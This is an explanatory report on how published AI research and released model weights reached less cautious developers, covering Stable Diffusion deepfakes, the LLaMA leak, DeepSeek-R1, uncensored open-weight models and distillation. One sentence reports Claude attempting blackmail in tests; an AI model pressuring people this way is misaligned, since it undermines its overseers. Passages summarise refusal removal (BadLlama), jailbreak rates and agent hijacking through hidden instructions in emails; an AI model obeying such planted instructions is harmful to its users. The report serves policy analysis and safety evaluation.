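Laboratories already hold back some of their safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without a solution. Anthropic researchers have said they generally prefer to publish, but weigh a paper's benefits against possible misuse, commercial cost and the time it takes to write up.

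There is much less evidence that laboratories withhold safety research *because* it would improve other companies' models. They would have a motive to withhold some of it, such as work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge AI systems' answers to questions that are too hard for them to judge alone. Better judgements improve a model's training, so a method that works could be commercially valuable. But this motive doesn't show that laboratories have withheld research because of it. Known restrictions on publishing cover much more than safety work, and many unpublished results may be minor or not worth the time to write up.

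A laboratory may also keep a warning to itself to avoid embarrassment, even if the warning would not help anyone build a better model. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had attempted blackmail in tests, many news articles criticised Claude, although few other companies were publishing such results.

When a laboratory keeps its findings secret, others may repeat the work or release stronger models without a safeguard that a competitor has already developed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, offers one way to share such findings without publishing them. Sharing a method like RLHF only within the group would keep it from helping outsiders build better products, but careless developers outside the group would also go without any safeguards it provides.

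## Stable Diffusion and LLaMA: what people did with released weights

Developers who copied RLHF from a paper still had to train their own models, but released weights come already trained. Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Meta, the owner of Facebook, intended its language model LLaMA only for approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights in March 2023. Four months later, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, to the public.

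| | Stable Diffusion | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the public got it | Deliberate release, August 2022 | Leak, March 2023 | Deliberate release, July 2023 |
| Technical safeguard | Image filter | None | Refusals trained into the chat version |
| Licence terms | Commercial use allowed, some harmful uses banned | Non-commercial research only | Commercial use allowed, military and some other uses banned |
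| Time until people got round the protection | Days at most | About a week after the announcement | Less than four months |

### A filter that anyone could switch off

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description. OpenAI's DALL-E already did this, but only on OpenAI's computers. Stability AI "released the whole thing" (Willison, 2022), so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run Stable Diffusion at home. In a submission to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said it released models openly so developers could freely adapt them and build new applications.

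Stable Diffusion came with two protections. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence that allowed commercial use but banned purposes such as breaking the law or discriminating against people. The company also included a filter that tried to detect and block offensive pictures. The filter was on by default, but ActuIA, an AI news site, reported that users could disable it. Stability AI could not prevent this because the filter ran on the user's own computer.

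Stable Diffusion leaked on the message board 4chan before its official release. Mind Matters (2022) quoted a TechCrunch report that several threads there were about AI-generated pornography, including nude pictures of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". Two days after the official release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual images made with the model.

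Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for its next major version, which is harder to undo than a filter. But people could keep using older versions, as Common Sense Media notes in *Stable Diffusion*. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that version 1.5, from October 2022, still had more than three million downloads a month over two years later.

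### Fake pictures of real people

Hawkins and his colleagues at Oxford studied how easily people could obtain a model built to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants (versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular purpose) labeled "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

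Some of the people depicted were not celebrities. More than 1,000 variants had a label related to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted individual women. The researchers also checked 15,349 variants by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, and identified 2,083 as deepfake variants. Of those, 96% depicted women.

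Making a variant takes little effort. Many creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial advertised a time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from the descriptions and tutorials, and did not make any deepfakes themselves for ethical reasons.

The study's data cover public files, their downloads and what their creators wrote about them, but not how many pictures people made. Someone might download a variant and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. The data also leave out variants that people share privately, and identifying those used for sexual images involves guesswork. Creators had labelled 4,998 of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 77 "nude". Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Its rules were less clear about models that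 could make such pictures but whose pages displayed none.

Many of the variants came from Flux rather than Stable Diffusion. Flux is an open-weight image model that another company, Black Forest Labs, released in August 2024.

### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, first noticed AI-generated ones in spring 2023. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 images, not counting videos, in the first half of 2026, about 40% more images than in all of 2025.

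| Realistic AI-generated material found by IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | no figure |

The 2024 figure for still images is an estimate. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put the combined total for images and videos in 2025 at 14% above the 2024 total, and there were almost no videos in 2024. The numbers of reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

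The trend depends on what one counts. Between 2024 and 2025, still images apparently fell by about a third, while reports more than doubled and videos went from almost none to thousands. Offenders sometimes make large sets of pictures of the same child, so a few discoveries can greatly change the image count. AI-generated images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

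These figures cover only what the charity's analysts found and assessed, so they leave out pictures that never left an offender's computer. Analysts can often tell that a picture is artificial only because they recognise the victim, so they may be counting some AI-generated images as photographs.

The IWF's figures also do not identify the models involved. Offenders often train models on pictures of real victims, which usually requires access to the weights. Open-weight models therefore probably produced a good part of the total, but nobody can say how much came from Stable Diffusion.

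The British government has responded by making it illegal to adapt a model to produce such images or to distribute the adapted model. Developing one is punishable by up to five years in prison. The law can deter and punish people, but it does not remove the copies they already have.

### LLaMA and a $600 chatbot

Meta trained LLaMA only to predict text, with no filter or trained refusals, and relied on controlling who received it. Researchers applied for access, and Meta approved them case by case for non-commercial work. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them.

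The leak mattered because LLaMA was small for its ability. According to Meta, the version with 13 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. BLOOM, a model the size of GPT-3 that anyone could already download, needed a server with several expensive chips. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop.

That same month, Stanford University researchers turned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its GPT-3.5 models generate 52,000 example instructions with answers. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them cost less than $100. OpenAI had paid contractors to teach GPT-3 similar behaviour, and the Stanford team got much of the benefit through distillation.

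Five of Alpaca's creators then compared its answers with those of the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, and it measured the quality of answers to everyday requests rather than safety or depth of knowledge.

Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online and withdrew it within about a week, saying that hosting was costly and the content filters were inadequate. The chatbot also made things up, including the wrong capital for Tanzania. The team could withdraw the demonstration because it ran on their own servers. But they had already published the 52,000 training examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could make a similar chatbot.

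### The price of removing Llama 2's refusals

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported undoing this training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200, without a serious loss of general ability. Some of the same researchers then removed the refusal training from the 70-billion-parameter version on a single graphics chip, again for less than $200. In their tests, the altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

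Meta had spent far more than $200 on making the model safe, but anyone who removed its refusals kept the capabilities Meta had paid to develop. The refusals still protected people who used the unmodified model.

### A military chatbot in China

Meta's licence also banned military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of them were from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the researchers had fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and to gather and process intelligence. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

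Meta told the reporters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little more. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that people can modify an open model for uses its developer forbids, and that Meta's ban on military applications is difficult to enforce. It is also unclear which terms applied, because Pomfret and Pang identified the model as Llama 2 but gave the release date of the original LLaMA, which had a different licence.

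It is doubtful that the Chinese army gained much. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone was using the system. They had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean." She questioned what so little data could have achieved. Pineau had an interest in playing the matter down, but the number is small compared with the trillions of words that developers use to train leading models.

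China already had many AI laboratories, so the Chinese army had other ways to get a language model. Llama may have saved these researchers some time and money, but they could probably soon have got nearly all of what it offered from a Chinese developer.

### Counting models that no longer refuse

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for language models that people had deliberately altered to stop them refusing requests. The search, which covered January 2024 to early March 2026, found 3,471 such models and 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. Models based on Llama made up roughly three in ten of the total, as did models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

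At least 1,055 accounts produced the altered models, and most of those accounts published only one. After a tool that automated the work appeared in late 2025, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an altered model. It classed a quarter of these as openly malicious, meaning their creators designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots.

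Some of the developers are businesses. Venice.ai, which sells access to many companies' models, commissioned an altered version of a model from the French company Mistral and reported that the altered version refused only 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

These counts are rough. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and did not have people check the sorting. It counted entries on a website, so the same weights may be counted more than once. It missed models that people share privately or on other sites, and it did not publish a download total.

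10a Labs cites two studies from 2025, one that found 8,608 altered models and another that found about 11,000. The first also found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so a model included in these counts may still refuse some. None of the three counts shows how many people used the models or whether anyone came to harm.

### Why weights help the least skilled and cannot be recalled

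Releasing weights helps the least skilled people more than other forms of release do, because others have already done most of the skilled work. Stability AI paid to train Stable Diffusion, and 2,804 Civitai users uploaded the celebrity variants, though they may not have fine-tuned all of them themselves. Everyone else only had to download a file. The variants were downloaded more than 5,000 times per uploader on average, although one person may account for many downloads.

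Ease of use matters more here than the number of models available. The number of new GitHub projects based on altered language models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new altered models and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a language model with a single command.

A laboratory cannot recall released weights because downloaded copies run without contacting the laboratory. A website can delete its own copy, but others often remain elsewhere. One account responsible for 936 of the repackaged language models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of those models were still circulating.

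People can also learn to do more with old weights than anyone could when the developer released them. According to Hawkins and colleagues, fine-tuning image models was expensive and hard to control at first, and few open models were fine-tuned much before 2024. Cheaper techniques later let hobbyists do it. In December 2024 alone, Civitai users uploaded almost 2,400 model variants made to depict celebrities. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider what other people may be able to do with it years later. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate part of this by training the model for dangerous tasks itself.

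### Other uses, and what would have happened anyway

Most of the people who downloaded these models wanted them for something other than deepfakes or sexual images. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that the Oxford researchers checked on Civitai, deepfake variants made up 8.5% of downloads and openly sexual ones 3.4%. Some of the other variants may have served the same purposes under less obvious names, but people also use image models for animation, architecture, teaching and advertising.

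The same weights have helped defenders. Researchers at the University of Chicago used Stable Diffusion to develop Glaze, which slightly alters artists' pictures so that image models cannot easily learn to copy the artists' style. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 to make Llama Guard, a filter that checks users' requests to a chatbot and its answers. A Swiss-led team adapted Llama 2 to medicine, producing a model that a hospital could test on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. *BadLlama*, which showed how little protection the refusals gave, also required access to the weights.

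It is much harder to estimate how much of the harm would have happened without these releases. People made fake nude pictures with photo-editing software long before Stable Diffusion, and sexual deepfakes already had their own websites. But editing each picture takes skill and time, whereas a fine-tuned model can produce any number of pictures from written requests. DALL-E and other closed models had filters that made such pictures harder to create. Stable Diffusion therefore probably added a good deal of harm at first, though another developer might have released a similar model within a year or two.

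The LLaMA leak may have made less difference. It gave less cautious developers a head start of about four months before Meta released Llama 2. This assumes Meta would have released Llama 2 openly anyway, but the excitement over the leaked model may have influenced its decision.

Chinese models have since made it harder to judge the effect of any one company's restraint. The share of newly published altered language models and copies that were based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed close to half. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen because it was widely available, not because it was Chinese. If Meta had stopped releasing weights in 2024, many of these people would presumably have used Qwen sooner.

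A new release can add to the harm even when similar models are already public. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Flux appeared, yet uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month. Among the variants that the Oxford researchers checked by hand, 1,271 deepfake variants were based on Flux, which had been out for less than five months, and 810 were based on Stable Diffusion. The researchers selected variants by name, so they may have missed many based on Stable Diffusion, and cheaper fine-tuning may explain part of the increase. But Flux also made better pictures than Stable Diffusion, so releasing it still added some risk.

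## DeepSeek-R1: a published recipe for training reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company published o1's results but not its method, so other developers learned that such a model was possible but not how to make one. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, and a paper on how to train it.

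### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that reinforcement learning could teach a model to make much better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out as it solves a problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1, the model trained this way, solved 74%.

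Two graphs in the announcement were probably the most useful part for competitors. They showed o1's AIME score rising steadily as OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning and as it spent longer on each problem. A rival could infer that using more computing power for either would probably improve its own model's scores.

OpenAI did not say how large o1 was, which questions it was trained on or how the company scored its answers. It published a few chains of thought as examples, but showed customers only a summary, partly for safety. OpenAI wanted to search the chains for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user, so it avoided training the model to make them presentable, and it did not want to show customers the raw result. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival could have used the full chains as training examples.

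Outsiders could still guess at the general approach. Floris van Doorn (2024) posted a link to the announcement in an online chat about theorem-proving software, and minutes later Jason Rute replied that it resembled systems for formal proofs, which combine search with reinforcement learning. But a developer would have had to find a version of the idea that worked.

The announcement also described a safety benefit from teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them. On difficult harmful prompts, safe responses rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for a preview version of o1. Competitors had about as much information for copying this safety training as for copying the model's mathematical ability.

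### Rewarding answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of what OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had trained to predict text. It then gave the model questions whose answers a program could check, including mathematics problems, programming tasks and logic puzzles.

The model makes 16 attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer. A program compares mathematics answers with the known ones and runs code on a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The content of the reasoning is not graded, but the model earns a separate reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the right format.

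Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes four attempts to multiply 17 by 24, and only one gives the correct answer, 408. Without the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

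| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Reward − average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 388 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes attempts like the second more likely and attempts like the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result always counts for more. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the questions some of the time.

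DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older, widely used method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning but did considerably worse with a common default setting. GRPO, the simpler method, is therefore especially helpful to developers without reinforcement learning specialists.

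DeepSeek avoided a reward model for reasoning tasks because the main model can learn to get high scores from it without solving the problem. A program that checks the answer is harder to exploit, but relying on one limits the recipe to subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs for this reason, and it found no equally reliable way to score writing.

### Turning a reasoning model into a product

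DeepSeek called the first result R1-Zero. Training on about 5.3 million attempts raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not taught the model to check its work, but V3-Base had already been trained on web pages that included many worked solutions. American companies have accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

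R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

| Stage | Training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable worked solutions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with a reward for keeping to one language |
| 3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base afresh on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning from the stage 2 model |
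| 4 | More reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpful and harmless answers |

The last stage included most of the safety training that DeepSeek describes. The company trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1-Zero, which had none of this training, scored two percentage points lower than R1 on the AIME. A developer who wants a model for mathematics can therefore copy the first part of the recipe, leave out the safety training, and lose almost no performance.

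### How well it worked and what it cost

The table compares R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base. OpenAI reported the o1 scores for a later version of the model than the one it announced in September.

| Mathematics test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% | no figure |

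DeepSeek removed test questions from its training data when the wording matched, but it could not rule out rephrased copies. The 2025 AIME is a better check because its problems came out after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%, so most of R1's gain did not come from seeing test questions in training.

DeepSeek later put the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming it had rented the chips at $2 an hour. The figure covers R1-Zero, R1 and some of the data preparation. It leaves out staff, trial runs on a smaller model and, above all, the training of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A developer starting from nothing could not have made R1 for $294,000, but DeepSeek had also released V3 openly, so other developers could start from that model.

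It is unclear how much o1 helped DeepSeek build R1. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3 took 23 months, whereas R1 came only four months after o1. But DeepSeek had already published GRPO, a way to improve mathematical reasoning, early in 2024, so it might soon have built a similar model without o1. The main effect of OpenAI's graphs may have been that DeepSeek spent more on work it had already begun.

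Other developers gained much more from R1 than from the o1 announcement. They could read R1's full chains of thought, run the model themselves and use it for almost any purpose under its MIT licence. OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought private, but its competitors had a good substitute four months after the announcement.

### Smaller models and cheap copies

DeepSeek also distilled R1's abilities into six smaller models by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions.

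Training smaller models on R1's outputs worked better than applying its recipe to them directly. When Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it reached 47% on the AIME. The same model reached 72.6% when they trained it on R1's examples instead. The distilled models did not go through stage 4, so they received no reinforcement learning for harmless answers, though some of the general examples they were trained on may have included refusals.

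Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the R1-Zero method in a model with three billion parameters for about $30. Their project, TinyZero, trained the model on multiplication and on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. It showed that the method worked on a small scale, but it did not produce a general reasoning model.

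In February 2025, another Berkeley team spent about $4,500 on more reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. The resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored 43% on the 2024 AIME. It too was mainly a mathematics model. The project was cheap partly because Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid for the earlier training. Both projects depended on released weights as well as a published method.

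### Did DeepSeek skip safety evaluation?

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI compared what companies disclosed about their tests. It looked for tests of what dangerous tasks a model could do before the developer added safeguards, and for tests of whether the finished safeguards worked. It found no reports of either for R1. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and its safety training suggests that it had at least considered the problem. But people who downloaded R1 in January 2025 had no safety test results from DeepSeek.

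In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months because the leaders of the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, could not decide what to do.

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered both ability and security.

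In one test using a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something harmful. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware.

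CAISI is not a neutral judge. The government had asked it to assess "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The DeepSeek results are also limited because they do not reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using developers' online services. It can only have done this with the open-weight models.

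### The safety report DeepSeek added

Also in September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. This version added the training cost and a safety report that strongly supports CAISI's finding about jailbreaks. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as crime, discrimination and privacy, then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample its judgements agreed with people's more than 95% of the time.

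| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Guo and colleagues describe R1's own safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because other companies' models were tested with any filters those companies used.

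The filter on DeepSeek's own service searches each user's message for risky keywords and has V3 review the flagged conversations. This cuts unsafe answers to plain questions by about two-thirds. With jailbreaks, it blocks nearly all unsafe answers, but the service then rejects 87% of requests. People who download R1 get only the weights, so they have the unfiltered model in the first row of the table unless they build a filter themselves.

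R1 was also much easier to jailbreak than V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. DeepSeek trained the two models differently, so it isn't certain that learning to reason caused the difference. DeepSeek warns that better reasoning lets a jailbroken R1 give dangerous plans that are more workable, and that fine-tuning could weaken its safeguards further.

Eight months after the release, the report filled part of the gap that FAR.AI had found. It measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, but not how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

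### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

The latest Chinese models have more independent test results, but their developers' own reporting is still uneven. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had published coding results but none for cyberattack ability, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards.

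In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

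Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or other offensive hacking. But it was less capable than the best American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on a test of exploit-building, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

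These results came from a limited set of tests, and the agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore show what each model can do, but not how easily the public could get the same help. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights and a technical report.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has had less safety scrutiny. CAISI tested its abilities and costs in April 2026 but not its safeguards. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind the leaders on CAISI's. If CAISI is right, other developers have somewhat longer to prepare before a new ability appears in a downloadable model.

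For Alibaba, FAR.AI found only basic safeguard tests of Qwen-2.5, now an old model. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, Qwen-2.5 gave unsafe answers 29.7% of the time, close to GPT-4o's result. DeepSeek is Alibaba's rival, but it had no obvious reason to make Qwen look better than R1.

All these safeguard tests probably understate the risk from open weights. CAISI used only prompts to try to bypass GLM-5.2's refusals, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

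### Caution differs between companies and changes over time

Calling DeepSeek a less cautious developer arguably treats its behaviour in January 2025 as permanent. DeepSeek has since published a long safety report, and Z.ai has worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. These companies also do not all behave alike. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested, although Z.ai's missing test results show that a framework does not guarantee disclosure.

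American companies have left gaps too. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that Meta wrote only one vague sentence about whether Llama 3.1 could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and Anthropic reported tests of Claude 3.5 only on versions that rarely refused. OpenAI disclosed more about o1 than the others did about their models, but it launched Deep Research, which used its newer o3 model, before publishing the safety results. When FAR.AI turned chemistry questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them.

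Openness does not fully explain why some developers are less cautious than others. The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reported more safety testing than most developers do for open models. A laboratory that wants to know whether its research will help less cautious developers therefore has to look at what each likely recipient tests and publishes, and check again as new models come out.

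The leading developers are also only some of the recipients. Guo and colleagues recommend that any company offering R1 to the public add a filter like DeepSeek's, and they published the instructions V3 follows when reviewing a conversation. A careful company can copy these instructions, but doing so is voluntary. By the time of CAISI's 2025 evaluation, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and nobody knows how many people running them had added a filter.

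## Claude and GPT: rivals training on a model's answers

DeepSeek published R1's weights and the method behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither for their leading models, Claude and GPT, and sell only access to them. Other developers can still distill these models by training on their answers, as Stanford's researchers did on a small scale with Alpaca. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a far larger scale, through networks of fraudulent accounts.

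Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses "adversarial" for cases in which someone covertly trains on another company's outputs, often in breach of that company's terms of use.

American companies have spent heavily to protect their weights from theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses this protection because it doesn't require the weights.

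### How a student learns from its teacher's answers

The developer needs questions that require the skill it wants its model to learn, such as fixing software bugs. It can write them itself, take them from its customers' conversations or have the teacher generate more. It then sends the questions to the teacher, saves the answers, removes the poor ones and uses the rest as training examples.

The student then tries to predict each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its error:

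*error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)*

If the student gave that token a probability of 10%, the error is 2.30. Once training has raised the probability to 60%, the error falls to 0.51. One token teaches the student very little, but a long answer contains thousands of them. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model received little more than a single right-or-wrong score for a whole attempt at a problem.

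The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The teacher does the job of the reward model that OpenAI had trained on its contractors' rankings. This kind of grading is especially useful for work that a program cannot check, such as writing.

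Only some developers can make use of a teacher's answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has. The developer also needs a decent model to start from. Distillation therefore suits companies that have chips and engineers but trail the leaders, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would predict. Smaller groups benefit later if those companies release the student's weights.

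### Why safeguards need not carry over

Some of Claude's safeguards are filters and account monitoring that run alongside the model. A model trained on Claude's answers cannot learn these safeguards from them, because they are not part of the text.

A student model trained on many of the teacher's refusals would learn to refuse too. But a rival that wants a better programming model mostly asks programming questions, which the teacher seldom refuses, so the training data contains many examples of skilled programming and very few of caution.

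Distillation may also pass on skills that the collected exchanges barely cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, likewise believes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little or nothing from the original model's safety training.

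Independent experiments suggest that a student model can acquire safety training if its developer wants it to. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes passing safety from a small teacher to a Llama model with three billion parameters by mixing safety lessons with ordinary instructions. When the researchers left out the ordinary instructions, the student's score for general usefulness fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, and it became easier to attack. The teacher guides the student on every token the student writes, so a customer who receives only finished answers could not copy the method exactly.

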